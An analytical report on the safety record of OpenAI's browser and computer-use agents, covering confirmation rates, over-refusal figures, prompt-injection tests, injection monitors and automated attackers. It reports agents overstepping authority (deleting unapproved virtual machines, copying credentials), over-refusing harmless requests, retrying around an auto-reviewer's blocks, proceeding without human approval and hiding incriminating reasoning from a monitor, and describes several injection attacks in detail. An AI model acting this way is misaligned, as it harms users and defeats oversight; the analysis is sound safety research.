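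OpenAI closed Operator because ChatGPT agent had taken over its functions. It kept the Operator site running for "a few more weeks" after 17 July 2025 and has since confirmed that the site is no longer accessible. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either. OpenAI directs the agent's users to ChatGPT Work, a product for longer tasks that launched in July 2026, but gives no date or reason for the agent's closure.

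OpenAI explained more when it closed Atlas. It announced the closure on 9 July 2026, a month before the browser's last day on 9 August. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI said it was moving the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and building on what it had learned from Atlas. In a launch-day statement quoted in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, OpenAI thanked users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" for teaching it how agents could help with browsing and work.

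The commercial explanation for Atlas's closure comes from the press. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes an effort to merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into a single desktop app, cut "side quests" and catch up with Anthropic. Consolidation is a convincing explanation, because The Wall Street Journal had reported the plan for a single app in March and OpenAI had recently closed its video app, Sora. The Next Web also mentions that researchers had tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking login details, but it doesn't give this as a cause. When OpenAI told users to leave Atlas, it did raise security, because a discontinued browser may stop getting security updates. That risk results from the decision to close Atlas and doesn't show that a security problem led to it.

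OpenAI closed Atlas, whose agent mode could not open files on the user's computer or use other apps. According to OpenAI, the ChatGPT desktop app that replaced it has its own browser and can also work with local files and apps.

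## How often did agents make costly mistakes, and did asking for confirmation help?

Before launching Operator, OpenAI tested how often the agent made mistakes without its safeguards. It used 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

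- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk, and did this twice.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

Only the food order cost money, and it was probably the least serious of the five. The wrong reminder takes seconds to correct, but people who rely on reminders for their medication may have no reason to check the date. Restoring the labels means working out which emails had them.

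A sample of 100 prompts gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If each serious error came from a different task, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. OpenAI also had to guess what users would ask for, because Operator had no users yet.

### Which actions needed approval

OpenAI graded both tasks (users' goals) and the individual actions within them by how severe and how reversible any harm would be. When a user bought shoes, Operator needed approval only for the last action, completing the purchase, because that action spent money. Deleting a calendar event also needed approval. OpenAI judged some tasks, such as stock trades, too risky even with approval, so Operator refused them.

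Operator received these rules in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's request. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes at length from a copy extracted by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Operator had to ask the user before the final step of any task with "external side effects", including purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments and messages. It was not supposed to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

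All five serious errors seem to fall under this rule. If Operator had followed it perfectly, the user would have had a chance to stop each one.

### How often Operator asked

OpenAI tested whether Operator asked for confirmation on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Average recall was 92%, which means Operator failed to ask on about 49 tasks if every task counted equally. OpenAI didn't publish results for each category, so Operator may have asked much less often for some kinds of action.

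OpenAI also said that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%, but it didn't explain how it calculated this. The figure looks optimistic because, if the 92% recall also applied to these mistakes, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were asked about to reach it. OpenAI may have weighted mistakes by severity or used another method, but the 90% and 92% figures are so close that it probably assumed users would pay attention and didn't test whether they did.

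Some confirmation requests are also easier to check than others. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator has drafted an email and asks whether to send it, naming the recipient, so the user can spot a wrong address. In another, it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them. The user can check the label but probably won't check every email. The two bulk label removals would have been hard to catch for the same reason.

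### Refusals and watch mode

On OpenAI's synthetic test set, Operator refused 94% of the banking transactions and high-stakes decisions it was supposed to refuse. Unlike a confirmation, a refusal protects even an inattentive user, but users then have to do those tasks themselves. When Operator failed to refuse, a confirmation could still stop the transaction, although the same model had to recognise the risk both times.

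The system prompt also ruled out tasks involving alcohol, cigarettes, gambling and song lyrics. Willison suspected that OpenAI included lyrics to avoid a fight with the music industry, so some refusals may have had little to do with costly mistakes. Users had to take over for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

Watch mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops supervising, would have applied to at least three of the five serious errors, since the misdirected email and the label removals all happened in email. OpenAI published recall figures for confirmations and refusals but did not report how many mistakes watch mode prevented. Even with watch mode, a user can stay active on the page without following what the agent does. The mode also makes the agent less useful, because users can't leave it to sort an inbox while they do something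 else.

### The cost in over-refusal

OpenAI made Operator especially cautious for its first release, so Operator refused many harmless requests. On the over-refusal part of OpenAI's standard ChatGPT test, Operator wrongly refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. These requests were written for a chatbot, so the results don't show how often Operator refused browser tasks such as ordering groceries.

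The caution had some benefit. On a harder set of requests for disallowed content, Operator avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

### What a 90% cut would mean for one user

If the 90% reduction applied equally to the five serious errors per 100 tasks, about one would remain in every 200 tasks. Someone who gave Operator ten tasks a day would then experience a serious error about once every 20 days, and 10,000 such users would experience about 500 a day in total.

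This estimate assumes that confirmations work as well for serious errors as for minor ones, although OpenAI gave only a single figure for both. It also assumes that the user's tasks resemble OpenAI's 100 prompts and that the user checks every confirmation request with the same care. Someone who mostly asks for restaurant searches would probably see fewer serious errors, because a search changes nothing. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which would put serious errors between nine days and seven weeks apart.

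### o3 Operator and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). On the same confirmation test, recall rose from 92% to 94%, and the agent asked before every financial transaction in the set. Over-refusal, or refusing requests unnecessarily, fell from 0.30 to 0.13. OpenAI reported this figure alongside its tests of harmful agent tasks, and it isn't the same measure as the 55% and 90% above. The new model also refused 100% of requests in the tests of illicit and prohibited financial activities, up from 97%.

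ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator that July, did about as well on confirmations but worse on refusals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a confirmation recall of 91.0%, which OpenAI called an underestimate caused by limitations in the test. The card also lists recall for the two Operator models as 90.8% and 92.1%, lower than the 92% and 94% OpenAI first published, without explaining the change. Differences of a point or two between cards therefore mean little.

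ChatGPT agent almost always asked for confirmation before critical actions. It scored 100% for completing financial transactions and editing permissions, and 99.9% for sending high-stakes communications. But it failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 2% for o3 Operator. A confirmation request might still have stopped an unwanted transfer, but the lower refusal rate left users more dependent on their own checking at a time when OpenAI was opening the agent to subscribers on cheaper plans.

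OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might accidentally share sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight. Eight tests are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate, because an agent that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a one-in-ten chance of passing them all.

### Confirmations and lost data in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI later tested computer use in its general models. It put the rules on confirmations in a system message, so it could change them quickly without retraining the model. Developers who used the models through the API could also set their own rules, so two products built on the same model may ask for confirmation before different actions.

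OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for asking for confirmation before financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communications and 0.94 for confirmations in general. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI released in July 2026. Recall for confirmations in general has changed little since the first Operator.

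| Model | Card published | General confirmation recall | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92%, later listed as 90.8% | not given |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94%, later listed as 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% |

The tests may have changed between rows, so the table can't show small improvements or declines. But throughout the table, OpenAI's models failed to ask for confirmation in roughly 6–9% of the cases where they should have, mostly for actions less critical than payments.

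OpenAI also began to measure accidental destruction of data. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on a test of whether a model preserves changes the user has made, up from 0.86 for GPT-5.4. A harder test asked the agent to undo its own changes after a long session and leave the user's work alone. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 undid its changes perfectly in 52% of cases, up from 18% for its predecessor, but preserved the user's work in only 57%, up from 53%. These cases were deliberately difficult, with workspaces that kept changing, so the 43% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users lose work.

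GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, scoring 0.83 against 0.88 on the version of the test in the GPT-5.6 card. When the test also required the model to complete the task correctly, both models scored 0.44. OpenAI had previously added cautious instructions to the prompt to prevent overwrites. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid them without those instructions, partly so that the agent could work more independently.

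### Did GPT-5.6 Sol exceed its users' authority?

OpenAI's own tests support the reports that Sol exceeded its users' authority more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had each model redo the final turn of past internal coding sessions. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol.

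In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the monitor's summary. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It killed running processes on them and force-removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected. In another case, Sol found login credentials in hidden local files and copied them to another machine to keep a job running, which the user hadn't authorised.

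OpenAI attributed such behaviour to models being too eager to finish a task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspected that Sol's greater persistence contributed to the increase. Confirmations are a poor safeguard against this, because an agent that treats an action as already allowed has no reason to ask.

The absolute rates were low. When OpenAI later repeated the simulation on 54,218 tasks, Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, about one per 740 tasks. The tasks were coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, so this rate doesn't cover shopping or email.

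OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 such flags in the same simulation for GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, less than half as many as for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, where OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to mention incriminating details. Part of the drop may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

### Testing agents with and without confirmations

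The Astra card also contains a better test of confirmations than OpenAI published for Operator. OpenAI ran its models on simulated office work, including email, web browsing and sales software, with and without the confirmation policy. It made the tasks adversarial by including ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often each model caused an unwanted outcome.

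| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by about 81%, fairly close to the 90% OpenAI claimed for Operator, but cut unauthorised messages by only about 35%. A purchase has a clear final step, usually a button that commits the user's money. But private data can leak through a form or message that looks like a routine part of the job, so the agent may not recognise that it should ask.

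The confirmation policy helped Astra much less because Astra made far fewer mistakes to begin with. Without the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions slightly less often than Sol did with it. Astra's better judgement therefore prevented as many of these transactions as adding confirmations did for Sol, the older model. Astra sent out private data more often with the policy (4.5%, up from 4.3%), but the difference is probably noise.

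Longer runs give agents more chances to exceed their limits. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. In one test, a dot completed a series of related tasks in which the limits on what it could do often changed without the user explicitly saying so. OpenAI found moderate violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. Typical violations included carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, and no run led to a severe breach. A user who approves one action at a time may still miss that the agent has drifted from the original request.

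OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several later cards, including an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, so these results may not describe its newest models.

### Mistakes outside the tests

All the mistake and confirmation rates OpenAI gave for Operator and ChatGPT agent come from test sets, not preview users. Most of what is known about mistakes in real use comes from individual cases.

Anthropic described two mistakes Claude made while demonstrations were being filmed for the 2024 launch. In one, Claude accidentally clicked the stop button on a screen recording, and the footage was lost. A rule requiring approval before consequential actions probably wouldn't have helped, because an agent has to predict what a click will do before it can ask about it. In the other, Claude stopped partway through a coding demonstration and browsed photos of Yellowstone National Park, which did no harm.

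For Operator, the best-known case is a journalist's 2025 report that the agent bought eggs without asking first. We have not confirmed the account, and it doesn't establish how often such purchases happened. If the account is accurate, Operator violated its instructions, which required confirmation before submitting a purchase, though not before adding the eggs to a cart. An occasional failure of this kind would fit OpenAI's figures, which show that the original Operator failed to ask for confirmation about 8% of the time across all categories. OpenAI first reported 100% recall in asking for confirmation of financial transactions with the o3 version in May 2025.

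Sol cleared virtual machines by mistake, and this is the best-documented deletion in actual use because OpenAI published its own monitor's summary of it. The user was an OpenAI employee working with a coding agent, not a customer using a browser preview.

### Do users read what they approve?

A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user notices the mistake. Users who see many prompts, almost all for correct actions, may start to approve them without reading. This problem, often called approval fatigue, could undo most of the benefit of confirmations. If Operator asked before 92% of the five serious errors but users caught only half of those, about 2.7 errors would remain per 100 tasks instead of 0.5. At ten tasks a day, that is one serious error roughly every four days.

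OpenAI's confirmation figures don't show whether this happens. They measure how often the agent asked, and OpenAI hasn't published with them how often users approved or refused, or how long they took to decide. The tests with and without the confirmation policy also don't measure whether real users would read the questions.

An approval rate alone would be hard to interpret because the right rate depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. In the test of 100 prompts, the agent made 13 errors. If each had happened in a different task and each task had ended with one confirmation question, careful users would have approved about 87% of the time, and a rate of 99% would suggest that users were missing errors. For a newer model that is nearly always right, 99% could be the correct rate. A better experiment would plant mistakes, such as a wrong recipient or date, and count how many users caught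 them after a week or a month of ordinary use.

OpenAI has tried to limit unnecessary questions. Operator's instructions ruled out confirmations for intermediate steps, and by July 2026 OpenAI had a test for whether agents ask permission when the task is already clear. Users probably pay more attention to each request when there are fewer of them, though OpenAI hasn't shown this with user data.

Another approach is to have a second model approve actions. OpenAI's Auto-review checks certain commands in Codex and blocks those it judges unsafe. OpenAI adapted it for dots, and Anthropic introduced automatic approval in Claude in Chrome. Using a model avoids the problem of users getting bored with prompts, but the model can misjudge what the user wanted. OpenAI found that Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action, which is also when asking the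 user would be most useful.

Asking for confirmation also helps only if the agent accepts the answer. After Auto-review blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of test runs at its highest reasoning setting, usually by retrying a similar command. Astra never did in the same test. But in simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead after receiving only automated messages, though it often asked the user before certain actions. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew no person had replied. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently with a real user.

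## What did OpenAI learn about prompt injection in Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas?

An attacker can write a web page or an email so that the wrong action looks like part of the user's task. OpenAI therefore tested Operator's resistance to prompt injection separately from its accidental mistakes. It collected 31 scenarios in which a program could check whether the agent had followed the planted instructions. Each had fooled some earlier version of the model. With no defences, the model followed the attacker 62% of the time. Extra instructions in the prompt lowered this to 47% on their own, and the final model, which OpenAI had also trained to resist attacks, failed 23% of the time. No whole number out of 31 comes to 62% or 47%, so OpenAI probably ran each scenario several times and averaged the results.

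### What the 31 scenarios can show

OpenAI used the same scenarios each time, so the drop from 62% to 23% is reasonable evidence that its defences worked against attacks it already knew. As an estimate of how often Operator would obey a hostile page on the open web, 23% could be too high or too low. It could be too high because most planted instructions there are probably cruder than attacks that had already worked on one of OpenAI's models. It could be too low because OpenAI could train the model on these attacks or similar ones, whereas a real attacker would replace attacks that stopped working with new ones. OpenAI didn't say whether it kept the 31 scenarios out of the training data.

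The result also depends on what counts as a failure. A rate of 23% is equivalent to about seven of the 31 scenarios, but OpenAI reviewed the examples by hand and found only one "truly concerning". In the others, the agent presumably did something that the automatic check counted as a failure but would have caused little harm. Counting only the concerning example would give a rate of about 3%. The prompt-injection monitor caught that example, and watch mode also covered it. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's judgement, because the only injection it published was the survey email that Operator handled correctly.

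### The prompt-injection monitor

The monitor is separate from the agent, so an attacker has to get past two models, and OpenAI can update the monitor without retraining the agent. OpenAI tuned the monitor for high recall, accepting some false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks.

The monitor caught 76 of the 77 attack attempts from red-teaming sessions in a test set, a recall of 99%. OpenAI called the missed attempt borderline and said it had not worked on Operator. Precision was 90%, so about eight of the monitor's roughly 84 alarms were false.

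After testers found new attacks in one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Such a quick fix is useful when attackers keep changing their methods, but the 99% probably describes attacks OpenAI had just updated the monitor to catch. For attacks OpenAI hasn't seen yet, 79% seems a better estimate, which means the monitor would miss about one in five.

The monitor's miss rate greatly affects how many attacks get past both defences. If the model follows 23% of attacks and the monitor independently misses 1% of them, about 0.23% of attacks get past both, or one in 435. If the monitor misses 21%, about 4.8% get past both, or one in 21. The true share may be even higher, because an instruction that looks like an ordinary part of the page could easily fool both models.

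### How many alarms would be real?

The monitor also raised 46 alarms on 13,704 harmless screens from normal Operator runs, a false alarm rate of about 0.34%. The chance of a false alarm is higher per task, because a task can involve many screens. If a task takes 50 screens and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false pause is 1 − (1 − 0.00336)⁵⁰, or about 15%.

Screens in the same task aren't independent, since consecutive screenshots often look almost the same, so false alarms would tend to cluster. Fewer than 15% of tasks might be interrupted, but a user who asked Operator to read a security blog full of sample attacks could get one pause after another.

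OpenAI did not publish how common attacks are in ordinary use. If one screen in 100,000 contained an attack, the monitor would have a 99% chance of catching it and would raise about 336 false alarms on the other screens. Only about 3 alarms in 1,000 would be real. If attacks were ten times as common, about 3% of alarms would be real. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, reached 90% in OpenAI's test because the test set contained so many attacks. It would reach 90% in ordinary use only if about one screen in 34 contained an attack.

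Under these assumptions, someone who gives the agent ten 50-screen tasks a day would see between one and two false pauses a day and one real attack every 200 days. By the time the real attack arrives, the user may well have stopped reading the warnings. OpenAI still had good reason to favour recall, since a false pause takes a few seconds and the user could lose the contents of a mailbox to a missed attack. But the protection depends on what the user does after the pause, which OpenAI's figures don't cover.

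### A new model for Operator

When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, it repeated the prompt injection test. The model's susceptibility fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one of the test's 31 scenarios. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and called it the "primary layer of defense". Developers using the model through OpenAI's API stayed on the older GPT-4o version.

Changing the model may have helped more than this test suggested. OpenAI later compared both versions of Operator with ChatGPT agent on different attacks, and the o3 version beat the GPT-4o version by 5 to 17 percentage points.

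### ChatGPT agent's extra tools

Besides a browser, ChatGPT agent had a terminal for running code and connectors for reading from services such as Google Drive. OpenAI warned that an injection could do more harm than in earlier products because the agent had several tools at once. For example, a hostile page could tell the agent to open a private document through a connector and paste its contents into a web form.

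The table shows how often each agent resisted the attacks in OpenAI's tests. Higher is better here, unlike in the test with 31 scenarios.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, scenarios from red teaming | 95% | 82% | 89% |
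| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must go and fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions more reliably than either version of Operator, but it was worse than the o3 version at resisting data theft. It failed 33% of the time when an attack required it to fetch the data first, compared with 25% for o3 Operator. These are weak results for a product that could read people's files and that OpenAI was about to offer on cheaper plans. They cover only the model's own behaviour, though, not the other defences OpenAI had around it.

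The nearly perfect score in the first row is weak evidence about the others, because OpenAI generated the examples for that test synthetically and the agent read them as text. The lower scores all come from the visual browser, where OpenAI based at least some of the scenarios on red teamers' findings.

Several cybersecurity organisations attacked ChatGPT agent before launch, while OpenAI's own testers focused on injections that could steal data. OpenAI said this work had shaped its defences throughout development. But it published no scores for the agent before and after red teaming, and it withheld the attacks and the resulting fixes to avoid helping attackers. Comparing the agent with Operator can't show the effect of red teaming either, because the underlying model and the tools also changed.

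OpenAI also restricted the agent's terminal, an obvious way to steal data because one command can send a file to any server. It limited the terminal's network access to GET requests, which fetch something from a server, and allowed these only for images, certain datasets (such as commonly used government ones) and related information. Limiting the destinations matters as much as limiting the type of request, because a GET request can carry stolen text in the web address.

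OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory, so that an injection couldn't extract what ChatGPT had stored about the user from earlier conversations. It listed no restriction specific to connectors, but said it had left some defences off the list. Watch mode and confirmations carried over from Operator. OpenAI said it might later revisit watch mode and the limits on the terminal and memory.

The terminal and memory restrictions, unlike training and monitoring, still work after an attack has fooled the model. An agent that can't reach an attacker's server from its terminal can't send files there that way, however convincing the attacker's instructions were. But the restrictions also block legitimate tasks, such as uploading a finished dataset or using a preference the user mentioned last week.

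### What Atlas's agent mode could not do

Agent mode in Atlas ran in the user's own browser, so OpenAI set different limits. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, or access saved passwords or autofill data. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent browsed without their accounts.

The ban on downloads makes it harder for an attacker to use a hostile page to get the agent to put malware on the computer. But blocking access to saved passwords doesn't protect a mailbox where the user is already signed in. Logged-out mode does, but it also rules out work in inboxes and calendars, and most of the other personal tasks that make a browser agent attractive. OpenAI recommended it for any task that didn't need a login, and otherwise suggested signing in only to the sites the task required. Both precautions depend on the user thinking about security before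 each task.

### An automated attacker

Two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI shipped a security update to the browser agent because its own automated attacker had found a new class of injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker as a large language model trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI rewarded the model when it got the browser agent to complete a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction, so that it would succeed more often.

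The attacker drafts an injection, such as the text of an email, and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the record shows that the agent flagged one sentence as suspicious, the attacker can rewrite that sentence and run the simulation again. It repeats this several times before choosing a final version.

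Outside attackers can't do this as easily, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI said this gave its own attacker an advantage and made it more likely to stay ahead of outsiders. Reinforcement learning also suits attacks that take many steps and can only be judged at the end. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red teaming found simple failures, such as getting an agent to output a particular phrase or make one unwanted tool call. The new attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports.

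In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent found the email, treated its instructions as the user's and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI's agents are supposed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but OpenAI's post doesn't say whether this one did.

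OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that still worked. By 22 December 2025, it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. It planned to imitate techniques it saw real attackers using.

OpenAI did not give the attacker's success rate before or after the retraining. The demonstration is good evidence that Atlas was vulnerable to a damaging attack and that OpenAI could find such attacks itself, but it doesn't show how much safer the update made the agent. OpenAI had published this kind of comparison for Operator, a much smaller preview, so Atlas users knew less about how well their agent had resisted attacks in tests than Operator's first users had.

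### "Unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface", meaning it gives attackers more ways in. Fortune (2025) reported the statement alongside attacks that outside researchers demonstrated soon after Atlas's launch.

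OpenAI's stated aim was still to make attacks harder and more expensive, and eventually to let people trust an agent as they would trust a competent colleague who knows about security. Ordinary software can often enforce a rule every time, but a language model has to judge which text to obey, which OpenAI said made "deterministic" guarantees challenging. OpenAI had earlier described research on an "instruction hierarchy", which trains models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. This improves their judgement, but they can still be wrong.

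The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. The two differ in at least one important way, since people vary in what they fall for, while millions of users may be running the same model. An attacker who finds a working injection can reuse it against all of them until OpenAI changes the model or blocks the attack. But OpenAI can also repair every copy at once, which nobody can do for people who fall for scams.

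OpenAI also advised users to give the agent narrow instructions. A broad one, such as "Review my emails and take whatever action is needed", makes it easier for a hostile email to dictate what the agent does. The advice is sensible, but an agent is less useful to someone who has to specify each step.

### Limiting the damage

By March 2026, OpenAI was focusing more on what happens after an attack succeeds. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Early injections could be as simple as a command to AI agents inserted into a Wikipedia article. A 2025 attack, reported to OpenAI by outside researchers, looked like an ordinary office email about a restructuring. It claimed that the user's assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing,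 it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process.

A filter would struggle to catch this email because nothing in its wording is obviously malicious. The filter would need to know whether the company really had such a compliance system. OpenAI compared the problem to detecting a lie without the necessary context, and said that filters which sort inputs into safe and malicious don't usually catch well-developed attacks. Ten months earlier, it had described a monitor that looks for suspicious screens as Operator's primary defence. OpenAI didn't say that its own monitors had failed, and it continued to use monitoring, but it no longer seemed to treat detection as its main defence.

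OpenAI now compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and training won't prevent every mistake, so the employer also caps the refunds. For an agent, OpenAI looks for combinations of a "source" (a way for an attacker to influence the agent) and a "sink" (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). A stranger's email is a source, and the ability to send data to an outside server is a sink. Stealing data this way requires both, so blocking the sink can stop the theft even when the email has fooled the agent.

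OpenAI built a safeguard called Safe Url on this principle. It is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. In Atlas, the safeguard covered page visits and bookmarks. It probably wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter, because the harm came from a message to the user's CEO and didn't require sending a secret through a web address.

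OpenAI also gave a rare but vague description of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT. Most try to extract private information from a conversation, and most of those OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses. OpenAI gave no counts, and its description can't cover attacks it didn't notice.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people with very sensitive information, goes further by restricting connections to outside services, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that OpenAI first offered it to businesses and schools, then opened it to all accounts in June 2026. Users who turn on this setting, OpenAI's strictest protection against prompt injection, lose live browsing and agent mode.

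### GPT-Red and the newer models

OpenAI also kept improving its automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that trains by playing against a group of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and still finish the user's task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could earn rewards by refusing everything, which would make it useless. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger attacks.

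In one test, human red teamers and GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1, a model from before this training, in the same scenarios. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. OpenAI didn't say how many attempts each side made, so the gap may partly be due to GPT-Red trying more often. Still, the result casts doubt on how much human red teaming could have found before Operator and ChatGPT agent launched. Testers may find few attacks on a vulnerable model if they look in the wrong places.

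GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The simulated copy made this easier than attacking a completely unfamiliar system.

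OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its precursors to train every main model since GPT-5.3. The table below gives the share of attacks that succeeded on several tests, so lower is better. These tests assess the general models behind OpenAI's later agents and involve connectors and other tools as well as browsing. The figures in the first two columns are 100% minus the resistance scores in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6.

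| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 35.1% | 57.7% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.9% | 43.2% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.2% | 30.3% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | not given | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | test dropped | test dropped | 0.21% | 8.5% |

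The connector test used known attacks and quickly stopped being informative. By GPT-5.4, almost none of them worked, while 30% of the stronger attacks on search and function-calling still did. OpenAI dropped both tests from the Astra card in September 2026 because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning scores were too close to perfect to show further progress. That is clearly true of the connector test but less clear for the search and function-calling test, where attacks on Sol had still worked 9% of the time.

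OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules, from indirect ones, in which the instructions come from a web page, an email or a tool. Browser agents mostly face indirect attacks, which are also harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of its indirect ones. The smaller models in the same family, Terra and Luna, failed on slightly fewer indirect attacks (3.32% and 2.94%), so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to fool.

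Astra's 0.21% rate against GPT-Red is about one-eighteenth of Sol's. But OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so part of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-Red attacks. Tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, give some idea of how well the improvement carries over to other attacks. They used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's 2026 competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

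That is a reduction to a bit under a third. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rates per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still a far smaller improvement than against GPT-Red. This calculation is rough, since some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, but it suggests that training against GPT-Red helps less against other people's attacks than OpenAI's own test implies. An attacker with 15 attempts would still succeed in about one scenario in 12, using attacks people wrote before Astra's release. Someone who could study Astra and adapt would probably do better.

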